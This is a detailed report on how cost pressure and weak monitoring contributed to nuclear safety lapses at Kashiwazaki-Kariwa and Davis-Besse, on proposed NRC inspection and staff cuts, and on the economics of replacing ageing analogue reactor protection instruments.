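### Warnings that led to nothing

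Several people noticed the slow repairs or the weak cover well before 2021.

- **Another TEPCO site.** In the 2015 fiscal year, reviewers from the company's other plants remarked on the slow repairs. A member of the security group replied that the plant had begun to stock spare parts. The reviewers also assumed that the substitutes were working, and did not look at them.
- **The contractor.** JNSS told the plant that smaller local staffing would delay the first response to faults. It also took its concerns about quality to the head of TEPCO's nuclear division, whose office told it to discuss them with the plant.
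- **Internal audit.** A special audit in the 2017 fiscal year recorded the long repairs, but the auditors did not recommend shortening them. The next year's audit did not follow up the number of days.
- **The guards.** The security group did not act on their doubts about the number of screens.
- **Meetings with the regulator.** In 2017 operators heard that management should provide the necessary resources. In 2019 they heard that too few guards for a substitute measure was unacceptable. TEPCO's security staff passed these remarks around by email and did not report them to the site superintendent as important.

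The security group's regular review of faults confirmed planned repair dates but did not check whether the repairs had been done. Its quarterly report did not discuss how long each fault had lasted. The group had a system for alerting security staff after 30 days, but only a few people used it and no company rule required it. The NRA inspectors thought TEPCO might have avoided the affair if this alert and two other informal checks had worked as intended.

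The head of the nuclear division had the clearest chance to intervene, because JNSS had gone directly to his office. TEPCO acknowledged that he could have ordered an inquiry and prevented the failures. The president heard nothing that would have alerted him. He told NRA inspectors that he had taken little interest in security because he assumed he could not be told the details.

### How far money was the cause

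TEPCO named three root causes: weak recognition of risk, weak understanding of conditions on the site, and a weak ability to correct itself. It listed "restraint of capital investment" and changes to the maintenance system without a technical evaluation among the background factors. The root causes explain why nobody stopped the decline, but not why the plant had old detectors and a reduced repair service at the same time. That happened because TEPCO renewed the lease without new equipment and cut the lease fees. TEPCO's own account gives a financial reason for both decisions.

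The independent committee emphasised knowledge and attitudes. In its view, the security group did not understand what was happening on the site and had no proper way of learning from experience. It also found that colleagues did not respect the group, and that some of the people involved saw its work as an obstacle to the smooth running of the plant. These findings are compatible with a financial explanation, since a group with low standing is badly placed to compete for money and staff. According to a reporter at an NRA press conference in September 2021, one respondent to the committee's survey wrote that TEPCO's most able people were concentrated in departments working on the restart. This is one person's opinion, but putting the restart first could plausibly have had that effect.

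In 2022, NRA inspectors found "a certain connection" between the detector failures and TEPCO's savings programme. In their 2023 report, they added that staff had described very hard demands for savings and said the plant treated budget guidelines as targets it had to meet, although head office regarded them as a rough guide. The inspectors inferred that the wish to cut costs had influenced the change from leasing to buying. Fuketa said that cost pressure had affected the security equipment, but that the evidence did not clearly show a strong link.

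At the same press conference, a reporter said that TEPCO's 2017 audit had praised the contract change for saving money, and that an NRA member had raised this earlier. Fuketa neither confirmed nor denied it. If the reporter was right, the audit praised one of the likely causes of the slow repairs it recorded.

Two comparisons suggest that cost pressure alone does not explain what happened at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. TEPCO's Fukushima Daini plant also considered buying its leased security equipment, but did not go ahead because its managers concluded that they lacked the people and the system to maintain it. The NRA also examined six other projects that had gone through the same savings programme, five of them safety works at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and one a radiation-work management system shared by TEPCO's three plants. It found discussion of wages, tendering and simpler specifications, but no sign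 that anyone had sacrificed safety performance to save money.

The difference was that engineers from the responsible departments took part in design reviews of the safety works, while only a few people considered the detector contract, on the ground that security information was confidential. Nobody organised a review of JNSS's warning. Fuketa said that in reactor safety many people can tell whether a saving reduces a safety margin. In security, few people see the details and few executives have any experience of it, so a company may not know whether it has saved money or given up protection. He also thought the standard of security depended too much on the individual in charge.

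The NRA's inspectors concluded that the problem was specific to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, not common to TEPCO or the industry. The comparison between plants supports this conclusion for intruder detectors, but TEPCO was also slow to repair a known fault at another plant. In February 2021 it disclosed that two seismometers in the reactor 3 building at Fukushima Daiichi had been broken since the previous year. TEPCO had known about the faults but not repaired them, so the seismometers did not record the strong earthquake of 13 February. They were there to measure how the damaged building responds to shaking, and those measurements cannot be made afterwards. TEPCO had therefore neglected one kind of monitor at a plant where it repaired intruder detectors promptly, though the episode does not show that it did so to save money.

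The evidence for a financial cause is stronger here than at WIPP: TEPCO made a dated decision to save lease fees, a contractor warned of the consequences, and the repair staff was smaller afterwards. But Fukushima Daini, under the same head office, kept its repair service, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restored its detectors within weeks once the regulator insisted, so the evidence does not establish that TEPCO could not afford working detectors. Cost pressure led to the proposal, and the belief that cameras were good enough allowed it to pass without anyone working out what the plant would lose.

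### Repairing the system

TEPCO drew up 36 corrective measures. It added repair technicians and security staff, stocked spares, and set inspection methods and replacement dates for each type of equipment. By April 2023 the NRA had spent 3,475 person-hours on the additional inspection.

Faults continued after TEPCO replaced detectors. In January 2023 inspectors watched a performance test of recently replaced detectors. Some sensed the test intrusion correctly, but the signal never reached the guards' control room. A check of the detectors alone would have missed this fault, which TEPCO had fixed by March. Also in January, staff found another detector switched off. According to TEPCO's list of security equipment faults, nobody had carried out the required operating check during a performance test the day before, so nobody noticed that detection was off. Substitute measures were in place until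 staff switched it back on.

False alarms were harder to eliminate. TEPCO had aimed to cut them to a tenth of their 2018 level by the end of March 2023. It missed the target, although the new detectors produced fewer than the old ones. The guards still had a heavy workload in bad weather, and the inspectors kept this issue open along with several others.

On 27 December 2023 the NRA decided to return the plant to category 1, as its secretariat had proposed in *Change of the Response Category* (2023). The decision ended the ban on moving fuel, which had lasted two years and eight months. The regulator continued to find smaller lapses. An NRA briefing from November 2024 lists three for the 2023 fiscal year, all rated "green", the mildest grade. In one, lighting used to watch a door on the boundary of a protected area temporarily stopped working. In another, staff misread a drug test and let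 an employee who had tested positive into a protected area. The third concerned access routes for emergency equipment.

TEPCO restarted reactor 6 in January 2026, the first reactor at the plant to run since 2012.

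## Davis-Besse and cost pressure on the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected that the reactor at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio had cracks and drafted an order to shut it down, but then let it run six weeks past the deadline. The owner, FirstEnergy, stopped the reactor on 16 February 2002 to refuel and inspect it. In early March, workers repairing a cracked tube in the reactor head, the steel lid of the reactor vessel, found a cavity beside the tube about five inches long, four to five inches wide and six inches deep. Acid had eaten through the full thickness of the structural steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was left to hold back cooling water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, called this the most serious safety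 issue for the US nuclear power industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

### A leak under the insulation

The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles pass through the head, most of them to guide control rods. The nozzle alloy can crack after years in hot water. Water then seeps up through the crack, most of it flashes to steam, and the acid collects on top of the head. In the root-cause analysis that the company sent the NRC in April 2002, investigators estimated that the leak had lasted at least three to four years (Bergendahl, 2002, *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*).

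Staff could hardly see the damaged part of the reactor vessel head. Insulation sat about two inches above the top of the head, and a steel structure enclosed both. The only access was through small drainage openings at the base of the structure, known as mouse holes. Inspectors could push a camera through them and see the edge of the head, but the three leaking nozzles were near the centre.

The remedy was to cut larger openings in the structure. Plant staff asked for this in March 1990, after acid from leaking joints higher up had dripped onto the head, and noted in their request that acid could damage the steel. In 1993 the plant decided the change was unnecessary for the time being, and it reviewed the question periodically. It eventually scheduled the work for the 2002 outage, then cancelled it because it planned to replace the whole head at the next outage. The investigators counted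 the deferral as a contributing cause and noted that nobody had technically evaluated it.

According to the root-cause analysis, staff believed that Davis-Besse was too young to have cracked nozzles and that cracks would appear first at older plants of the same design, giving warning. Other plants did report cracks first, in late 2000, but by the company's estimate Davis-Besse had already been leaking for a year or more.

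The missing access was more serious because the safety case, as at WIPP, relied on inspections to justify accepting a risk. In 1993 the owners of reactors of this make had argued that a leaking nozzle was no immediate danger, because it would leave visible deposits that staff would see at the next refuelling. They put the worst likely loss of steel at about one cubic inch a year. The cavity was irregular, but a box with its dimensions would hold more than 100 cubic inches, so the estimate was clearly far too low. In 1994 a Davis-Besse engineer pointed out that the plant had marked its commitment to inspect the head at every refuelling as complete, when it should have been permanent. The plant left it closed, arguing that its general procedure for acid corrosion covered the matter. Bergendahl's investigators found that inspections of the head were not a scheduled activity before 2002.

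### Radiation monitors with rust in their filters

Davis-Besse had working instruments that could detect a leak. Two identical radiation monitors sampled the air in the containment building, the thick concrete shell around the reactor. Each drew air through a filter that caught dust, a cartridge that trapped iodine, and then past a detector for radioactive gas. The licence required this monitoring because radioactivity in the air can be a sign of escaping coolant.

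Technicians normally changed the dust filters once a month. In March 1999 the filters began to clog early with boric acid, and by May the deposits had turned yellow or brown. A laboratory found that the deposits were mostly iron oxide, the main ingredient of rust. A second firm thought the fineness of the particles suggested a steam leak. For the next two years technicians changed the filters on the worse-affected monitor every one to three weeks. In 2001 a filter lasted about three days, and by November technicians were changing filters every other day.

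Staff understood from the start that the acid meant a coolant leak, and they searched for it during shutdowns in 1999 and 2000. They found a plausible source each time, first a set of leaking relief valves, which they dealt with in May 1999 by changing the pipework, and then the leaking joints above the head, which they repaired in 2000, but the filters kept clogging. The joints could not have caused the rust, because water leaking from them would not have passed through ordinary steel. In August 1999 staff also set up four large air filters inside the building because they thought the dust was left over from earlier work, but these made no notable difference.

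The building's air coolers fouled too. Staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and another 11 times by May 2001. Then the coolers stopped needing cleaning, although the nozzles were still leaking, and the investigators could only guess why.

Technicians moved one monitor's sampling point to a place where the filters lasted slightly longer. In November 2001 they put empty cartridges into the iodine channels of both monitors, which took those channels out of service. They did this because defective fuel had made the coolant more radioactive and leakage had increased, so the iodine detectors kept going off scale, which disabled the alarms on the other channels. But taking the iodine channels out of service also removed one of the measurements that had been showing a rising leak.

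Until then the monitors had been in service almost as intended, because technicians kept replacing the filters. Their low unavailability did not protect the plant, because replacing a clogged filter had become a maintenance task that a technician could complete without finding out where the rust came from. According to company slides on the investigation, *Davis Besse Nuclear Power Station*, the plant had a process for assessing hazards, but in later years staff did not apply it to the filters, the air coolers or the acid on the head.

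FirstEnergy thought it unclear whether these signs could have led anyone to the cavity in time. John Grobe, a regional director of reactor safety at the NRC, told Nuclear Engineering International that earlier identification would have prevented damage on this scale. The company's doubt is reasonable for the leakage readings, which could show that leakage was rising but could not distinguish a nozzle leak from any other. The rust is harder to excuse, because nobody connected the iron oxide that the laboratory had found in the filters with the hard, rust-coloured acid that engineers saw on the head a year later, in the 2000 outage.

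### Schedule and cost at the plant

The clearest sign of schedule pressure comes from that same outage. An engineer new to the plant supervised a crew that washed the head with hot water through the mouse holes. He ran out of time with some of the acid still there, because the head was due back on the reactor during the next shift. The outage managers agreed to stop because they thought further washing would take more time and expose workers to more radiation without removing the rest. Nobody wrote an evaluation of the decision to leave acid on the head.

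Workers had already put 282 hours into a job planned for 30 and had received 16 times the planned radiation dose, so the managers had not simply refused to spend. But a better method existed, since water at ten times the pressure cleared the deposits in 2002. The managers postponed the work to the next outage, when they expected to have the larger openings.

No comparable evidence shows that cost determined the decision about the openings. Bergendahl's report attributes it to the mistaken belief about the plant's age. Cost may have made that belief more welcome, but this is conjecture. For the plant as a whole, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, named putting production ahead of safety as the root cause, according to a leaked review reported by the Ohio broadcaster Ideastream Public Media (2002). The institute also warned other owners that they might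 have the same problem. Its finding carries some weight because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a member's failings. The NRC emphasised a different fault, telling FirstEnergy that the plant's staff had treated nozzle cracking as something that "can't happen", an attitude it called "complete denial", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Any savings to the company were small compared with the consequences. In April 2002 a FirstEnergy spokesman told Ideastream Public Media that repairing the head would cost $5 million to $10 million, while buying and installing a new one would cost $15 million to $20 million. Those figures exclude lost electricity sales while the plant was shut.

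### The order the NRC did not issue

In late 2000 and early 2001, other plants began to find cracked nozzles. Most of the cracks ran along the nozzle, but a few ran around it. If one of these went all the way round, the pressure could shoot the nozzle out of the reactor head and let coolant escape. In August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin to all 69 plants with pressurised water reactors. The 12 most susceptible plants were to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

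According to the NRC Inspector General's report *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), by mid-November one plant had obtained a 19-day extension, ten had inspected or agreed to do so, and only Davis-Besse was still resisting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling on 30 March 2002. It told senior officials that an extra shutdown would be expensive and might affect winter electricity supplies in north-western Ohio, and that inspection crews were hard to book and would receive more radiation. Inspections had found cracks in all six of the other reactors of the same make.

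On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent a draft shutdown order to his superior, and on the 21st it went to the commissioners. He wrote in the covering memorandum that without the inspections the NRC could not assure adequate protection of the public. The agency's lawyers had no objection. A few days later, a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked what the company could offer to make the order unnecessary.

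On 28 November FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, and until then to run the reactor slightly cooler, keep its backup safety systems available and assign an additional operator to respond to an accident. A group of 12 to 16 NRC staff then met to decide whether to accept the offer or issue the order, and three voted for the order. The manager in charge then asked only whether they expected a nozzle ejection or another significant event before 16 February. All agreed that this was unlikely. The director accepted the offer the next day.

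Neither date was based on a calculation of crack growth. The staff had chosen 31 December because it was the end of the year and gave owners five months to make arrangements. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be less safe on 5 January, nobody had a good answer. FirstEnergy said it could not get fuel before 16 February.

The decision therefore rested on a judgement of risk. The NRC later described the likelihood of an accident from nozzle ejection in those weeks as "acceptably small". At the time, its staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles for such decisions. It met the remaining one, which allows only a minimal increase in the risk of core damage. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. The licence permitted no such leaks and required a complete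 shutdown within 30 hours of identifying one. But nobody had physically confirmed a leak, and doing so would have required the inspection that FirstEnergy wanted to postpone.

The estimate also covered the wrong danger and left out corrosion of the head, which an NRC engineer told the investigators "was not on the radar screen". Yet according to Bergendahl's report, NRC staff had met reactor owners in August 1992 and raised the concern that acid could corrode the head.

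### The weight given to FirstEnergy's finances

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. NRC staff told his investigators that they considered what a shutdown would cost. One of the agency's goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners, and the director said he should take the "business case" into account as long as safety was maintained. There was also a practical argument for the delay, because an engineer believed that the country had only two sets of the necessary inspection equipment, so a plant that shut in December might have stood idle for weeks waiting for one.

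The commission rejected the finding. Its chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the staff had first agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern, and that safety had never given way to economics. He argued that the bulletin had allowed owners to justify a later date, that the cracks inspectors found in February were within the range the staff had predicted, and that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion nobody knew about. He conceded only that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier and made sure both sides understood FirstEnergy's commitments the same way.

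The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. George Mulley of the Inspector General's office told the trade magazine ENR that he stood by the report, but that it contained no accusation that the staff had given too much weight to finances or sacrificed public safety. On that reading, the staff thought both dates were safe enough and chose the one that cost the owner less. A regulator can defend such a choice if it has properly established that both dates are safe.

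Meserve's defence is weakest on the director's change of position. Within two weeks the director went from writing that the NRC could not assure adequate protection beyond December to accepting six more weeks. Investigators found no written analysis from that time of how much FirstEnergy's measures reduced the risk. Some staff, including senior managers, doubted that the earlier date and the lower temperature had any significant value. The NRC set out its reasoning a year later, in December 2002, when the inspection results were already known. The unanimous vote was also on the narrower question, although the three people who had wanted the order later told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection.

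The Inspector General's second criticism may matter more for monitoring. He found that the staff had informally come to demand absolute proof of a danger before shutting a plant, although the law required only that they lack reasonable assurance of safety. Demanding proof means that an owner benefits from not looking for problems. Meserve denied that the staff applied such a standard. Officials had mentioned the burden of defending an order in court, but FirstEnergy's president had told the director that the company would close the plant voluntarily, before the end of December, if the NRC telephoned to say this was necessary.

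If the corrosion had gone on for years, the six extra weeks probably made little difference. A later engineering study instead dated a sudden, rapid loss of steel to October or November 2001, which would make each extra week more dangerous than it had seemed. The rust in the filters from 1999 shows that corrosion had begun well before late 2001, but not how fast the cavity grew. FENOC, the FirstEnergy subsidiary that ran the plant, told the NRC that it still considered the root cause to be its own failure to carry out its corrosion programme properly (FENOC, 2007).

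On 13 March 2002 the NRC made any restart subject to its approval. It later rated the event "red", for high safety significance, and set up a special panel to oversee the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The reactor was still not running a year after the shutdown. According to an NRC fact sheet, the agency also gave inspectors more training in detecting corrosion and leaks, and introduced a review of safety culture meant to show sooner when an owner is no longer putting safety first. The training addressed a weakness, since the NRC's resident inspector had been shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor head during the 2000 outage, which GAO reproduced.

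### The proposal to cut inspection hours

By 2026 the NRC itself was also under pressure to economise. President Trump had ordered it to license reactors faster and to reorganise. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen reported for CNN that NRC staff had proposed in an internal document to cut annual inspection hours at operating plants by 40 percent.

| Type of inspection | Proposed cut in hours |
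|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | 56% |
| Security | 48% |
| Radiation protection | 38% |
| Reactor safety | 30% |
| All inspections | 40% |

The proposal did not affect the resident inspectors, typically two per plant. It needed approval from the five commissioners, who were still considering it when Nilsen wrote.

Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the reactor office, argued that the inspections to be cut "don't yield a lot of safety benefit". He said that emergency planning, security and radiation protection were mature programmes, and that inspectors found few problems in them because the owners now managed them well. An NRC spokesman added that safety and security performance had steadily improved since 2018 and that the agency could adjust the inspection hours if performance worsened. Inspections also take time from inspectors and plant staff, and hours spent on a well-run programme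 are not available for a doubtful one. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, wanted the agency to check afterwards whether the reduction had been right, though he did not object to a reduction in itself.

An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors had found things the plants had missed, some of them significant. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but feared that inspectors would overlook more and that more staff would leave. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, was more worried about the agency's independence. She pointed to the years before the Fukushima accident, when the Japanese authorities in effect let the plant's owner police itself.

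Groom's case depends on why inspectors report few findings. The programmes may be sound, owners may keep them sound because they expect inspections, or inspectors may have missed something. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the regulator raised no objection to security for years, and security is the area facing the second-largest cut. More hours alone may not be enough, since a resident inspector at Davis-Besse had seen the evidence and nothing followed. What inspectors examine and how they respond to an odd observation may matter as much as the total hours. The agency could test Groom's claim by cutting hours at some plants first and comparing the results.

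### The fall in staff

GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published on 28 September 2026, examined the NRC's workforce. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of a leaner agency, quotes GAO's main figures. The NRC had 2,957 employees in July 2024 and 2,477 in June 2026, a fall of 16 percent. About 740 people left and 270 joined. The agency dismissed only four of those who left, and nine in ten retired or resigned. GAO also reported that most stakeholders and NRC officials were "not concerned about NRC's ability to ensure safety" or to review applications on time.

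That finding reports opinions, some of them from officials of the agency under review. GAO considered it too soon to assess whether new working methods had made up for the lost staff, and the report's full title calls for the NRC to improve its assessment of its workforce needs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* quotes him as saying that the most experienced people had gone and that interns and fellows would replace them. Hiring has since recovered somewhat, and by the spring new arrivals again outnumbered departures.

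Freedom Bunker makes a fair point about staff numbers. The NRC grew to about 4,000 people by 2010 to handle an expected wave of applications for new reactors, and most of those applications came to nothing. In 2026, with fewer staff, it approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, having once estimated 36 for the same licence. NRC officials also expect efficiency measures to reduce staffing needs by about 300 positions. But all of this concerns licensing, where applicants notice delays and complain. Nobody is likely to notice for years if an inspector at an operating plant has too little time to ask why a filter is full of rust.

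The White House proposed a further reduction for the 2027 fiscal year. The NRC's request of $892.3 million is about 8 percent below the 2026 budget and would pay for 2,606 full-time posts, a 7 percent cut, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*. The agency employed fewer people than that in June, so it would still have some room to hire. The Inspector General's office, which investigated the Davis-Besse decision, would lose 24.2 percent of its funds.

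## Ageing instruments at American reactors and the cost of replacing them

Many American reactors still use analogue instruments, some as old as the plant, to detect a dangerous state and shut the reactor down. The owners have known for decades that this equipment is ageing. Cost is part of the reason they have kept it, as it was when TEPCO kept its intruder detectors. A replacement also needs the regulator's approval and can introduce a kind of fault that the old equipment does not have.

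In an analogue protection system, electronic trip units check sensor signals against set limits, and relays shut the reactor down if enough channels exceed them, all without software. All 104 power reactors operating in the United States in 2011 had started out with analogue equipment, according to Nuclear News' *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (2011). In Power Magazine's *Note on the Oconee Top Plant*, an NRC spokesman said that many plants had at least partly upgraded their control systems, including safety-related ones.

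The old protection systems have lasted partly because they work. In *Business Case Analysis for Digital Safety-Related Instrumentation & Control System Modernizations*, Hunton, England and colleagues (2020) found that they had a good record but were increasingly hard to maintain. Their study, written for the Light Water Reactor Sustainability programme that Idaho National Laboratory runs for the Department of Energy, examined Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. Four times a day, an operator there walked to a separate equipment room, copied readings from the gauges by hand and typed them into a database. When an alarm warned of a steam leak, someone had to go to that room to locate the leak.

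### Parts that nobody makes any more

Analogue electronics drift as they age, so technicians have to keep recalibrating them. Fewer technicians now know the old equipment, and fewer firms supply parts for it. At the Limerick nuclear plant, Hunton and colleagues found that spending on parts for one safety system had grown by more than 20 percent a year, when 3 to 5 percent is normal. At 20 percent, spending doubles about every four years. Parts spending for the other systems they examined grew by 6 to 9 percent a year.

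Higher prices explained most, but not all, of the increase. The chips on the system's circuit cards had become obsolete, so suppliers refurbished old cards, which failed more often. If some of those failures are hidden, the failure rate λ in the unavailability formula rises too.

The worst-affected system was apparently the backup that shuts the reactor down if the main protection system fails. It is an early digital system, so digital equipment becomes obsolete too.

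Plants also stockpile parts. Limerick's stock cost up to $900,000 a year in tied-up capital, which implies about $9 million worth of parts at the study's 10 percent cost of capital. Another option is reverse engineering, in which a firm works out an old part's design from a surviving example and builds a copy. But like-for-like replacements can cost nearly as much as a new digital system, and they leave the plant with the same limited functions.

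### A fault in every channel at once

According to Power Magazine's account of the Oconee plant in South Carolina, an owner can replace ordinary control equipment with a digital system without changing the plant's licence, but a new reactor protection system needs NRC approval. A high safety classification therefore makes old equipment harder to replace. At WIPP, by contrast, the monitors had a low classification, which let the contractor take them out of service without asking anyone.

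The NRC's main worry is software. Oconee's new reactor protection system has four channels, each with its own power source, and shuts the reactor down when any two detect a value beyond the limit, so one broken channel does no harm. But all four run the same software, and a programming error could make them all produce the same wrong result at the same moment. This is a common-cause failure, like the dirty lenses that disabled four gas detectors at once. Unlike the dirt, the error is present from the first day, and it appears only when the plant reaches the condition that triggers it. For such errors the shared fraction β is effectively 1, so adding channels with the same software does not help. A functional test will find the error only if it happens to reproduce the triggering condition.

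The NRC believed that quality control during software development had not reliably prevented such failures, even in high-integrity systems, according to an article by H. M. Hashemian in Nuclear Engineering International. The usual remedy is a backup that works differently. British regulators required a hard-wired backup at the Sizewell B reactor, and Finnish regulators required one at Olkiluoto 3.

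A digital upgrade may also leave the old sensors in place, as Oconee's did. Hashemian warned that the new electronics can be no more accurate than the readings they receive, and that blocked pressure lines and badly seated thermometers still cause errors at nuclear plants. His point is sound, although he has a commercial interest in it because he heads a firm that develops methods for checking sensors.

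### Oconee, 2003–2013

Duke Energy's three reactors at Oconee were the first in the United States to get a complete digital system for both shutting down the reactor and starting emergency cooling. Duke approved the project internally in 2003 and applied to the NRC in 2006. It withdrew the application because the supplier, Areva, had not finished the design and the NRC wanted to see final documents. Duke applied again in January 2008 and received approval in January 2010, after 142 document submissions, 16 supplements to the application and four audits. NRC staff also watched tests of the actual system in Germany.

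Some of the delay came from the regulator. The NRC had given general approval to Areva's system in 2000, but Duke had to explain how the system had changed since then. The agency was also issuing new guidance during the review. But Hashemian blamed the slow review mainly on Duke and Areva, because they had departed from long-established guidance without giving the NRC enough information to judge their alternatives. Areva, for instance, wanted to check the software with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed. The agency accepted factory tests instead, to avoid further delay.

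Workers installed the system at the first reactor in April and May 2011, during a refuelling outage that Duke had extended for the purpose. They replaced the old cabinets, reconnected the wiring and tested everything before startup. Operators trained on a simulator, and the training revealed a problem with the separate backup for emergency cooling, which Duke had added in case the software failed. The backup could change how operators should run the plant.

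The NRC also found that the designers had not fully considered how technicians would test the system while the reactor was running and still keep it able to protect the reactor. The agency's own review had missed this problem. The test procedures were not yet available at the time of the review, according to Nuclear News.

Nuclear News put the system's cost at $250 million. A later article in Nuclear Engineering International reported a cost of about $300 million for all three reactors and said the last installation was due in autumn 2013, ten years after Duke approved the project. According to Power Magazine, the plant's licence then ran to 2034, which left about two decades to use the system.

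Hunton and colleagues describe an upgrade from the 2000s that took more than ten years, cost more than $200 million and put other owners off for the next two decades. They do not name the plant, but the description fits Oconee.

### Limerick, 2020–2026

Exelon, which then owned Limerick, planned to combine three safety systems there on one digital platform. The backup shutdown system would move to a different platform, because NRC rules require it to be independent of the main protection system. In October 2021 the Department of Energy agreed to contribute $50 million, according to Nuclear News' *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick*. Exelon's nuclear plants then passed to a new company, Constellation. *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Pilot Project* describes the human-factors work, done with help from Idaho National Laboratory researchers, on how operators will use the new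 controls and displays.

On 6 January 2026, Constellation (2026) announced that the NRC had approved the $167 million upgrade. The company called it the first of its kind, and a government statement quoted by Nuclear News called it the first large-scale demonstration of a digital safety upgrade at an operating American plant. Oconee has a strong claim to have been first, but the description shows how few owners had followed it.

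The approval is the most important recent NRC decision on such upgrades. Constellation had applied by August 2023, so it waited more than two years, longer than Duke did after its second application. Yet the Limerick upgrade was meant to be the first of a major safety system to use a streamlined review procedure.

The price is also well above the 2020 estimate of $70 million to $120 million for both reactors. That estimate was meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and inflation or changes in the work may explain part of the difference.

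### What counts as a saving

*Pilot Business Case Analysis for Digital Infrastructure* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar calculation for Comanche Peak, a two-reactor plant in Texas. Both studies calculate net present value, which is today's value of all future savings minus the project's cost. Later savings count for less because the owner could have invested the money elsewhere.

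| | Limerick (2020 study) | Comanche Peak (2023 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems replaced | 4 | 22 |
| Cost of replacement | $70–120 million | $250 million |
| Jobs saved | 8–12 | 7 |
| Parts saved per year | $1.5–2.0 million | $0.7 million |
| Lost output avoided per year | not counted | $11.6 million |
| Payback period | 12–15 years | 17.8 years |
| Net present value | $50–80 million | $74 million over 30 years |

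The researchers altered the published figures to protect the owners' confidential data, so the figures show only the rough scale. The programme also aims to encourage plants to modernise, and each study's stated purpose is to show that upgrades can be economically justified.

At Limerick, the direct savings come to a little over $4 million a year. At that rate, the owner would need at least 17 years to recover even the lowest estimate of the cost. The payback is shorter in the study because the researchers expected the price of old parts to keep rising. They calculated the extra cost of keeping the old equipment as:

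**Extra cost = Σ M × [(1 + g)ⁿ − (1 + g₀)ⁿ] / (1 + k)ⁿ**

Here M is the current yearly spending on parts, g its observed growth rate, g₀ the normal growth rate, k the cost of capital and n the number of years from now. The sum covers the years in which the plant would avoid the cost. The result was between $50 million and $200 million in today's money for the system with the fastest-rising costs.

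When g is larger than k, each year adds more to the total than the year before, so the answer depends heavily on the most distant years. In the study's sample worksheet, which uses illustrative figures, the yearly parts bill for one system at both reactors rises from about $650,000 to $48 million by 2046. An owner would surely find another solution long before then. The formula is better evidence that Limerick could not keep the old system until its licence expired than of how much a replacement would save. The researchers also assumed that parts would remain available at some price. If parts ran out, the plant would have to replace the system anyway, perhaps in a hurry.

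At Comanche Peak, most of the saving comes from avoiding unplanned shutdowns. The plant had about three every nine years, lasting 14 days on average. Staff estimated that new equipment would have prevented most of them, although they could not confidently identify which component had failed each time.

These failures stop production, so the owner notices them immediately. Neither study puts a monetary value on reducing the chance of a hidden failure or an accident. Replacing the instruments that monitor the air in the containment building would save Comanche Peak about $7,000 a year in parts, compared with about $300,000 for the feedwater heater drain controls, which are not safety equipment. An owner that chose upgrades by these savings alone would replace the drain controls long before the air monitors.

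### Remaining life and the price of power

Hunton and colleagues also tested how the Comanche Peak result changed under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Payback period | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 30 more years of operation | 17.8 years | $74 million |
| Same, but 50 more years | 17.8 years | $685 million |
| Shutdowns every two years without the upgrade | 14.2 years | $231 million |
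| Upgrade costs $150 million | 14.5 years | $153 million |
| No shutdowns to avoid | 25.3 years | −$75 million |

The payback period is the same whether the plant operates for 30 or 50 years, but the longer life makes the investment worth about nine times as much. If the plant had only 15 years left, it would close before recovering the cost. For safety systems alone, the researchers thought an upgrade could pay for itself if the plant ran for at least another 10 to 15 years.

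An owner that is unsure whether its licence will be extended therefore has a reason to wait. Suppose a plant has 20 years left and an upgrade takes 18 years to pay for itself. If the owner waits five years for a licence decision and does not get the extension, the upgrade no longer pays, and the old instruments have to last another 15 years. Limerick's licences run to 2044 and 2049, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. Its older reactor had about 18 years left when Constellation announced the approval, which was enough for the estimated payback but left little margin for higher costs.

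The price of electricity matters just as much. The 2023 study assumed $30 per megawatt-hour in winter and $300 in summer, so a ten-day shutdown costs $8.7 million in winter and $87 million in summer. The main estimate assumes two winter shutdowns and one summer shutdown every nine years, and the summer one accounts for five-sixths of the lost revenue. If power sold for $30 all year, the upgrade would save only $2.9 million of revenue a year, and the study's other results suggest it would have to save roughly $6 million a year to break even.

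The case for replacing the instruments improved between 2020 and 2023, largely because the plants' financial prospects improved. In 2020, cheap gas and subsidised renewables were forcing some nuclear plants to close early, and an owner could reasonably doubt that a plant would run long enough to repay the cost of replacing its instruments. By 2023 the researchers were more optimistic because the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had given nuclear operators new financial incentives. Constellation presented the Limerick upgrade as part of a $5.1 billion investment in Pennsylvania.

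### Whether the caution was justified

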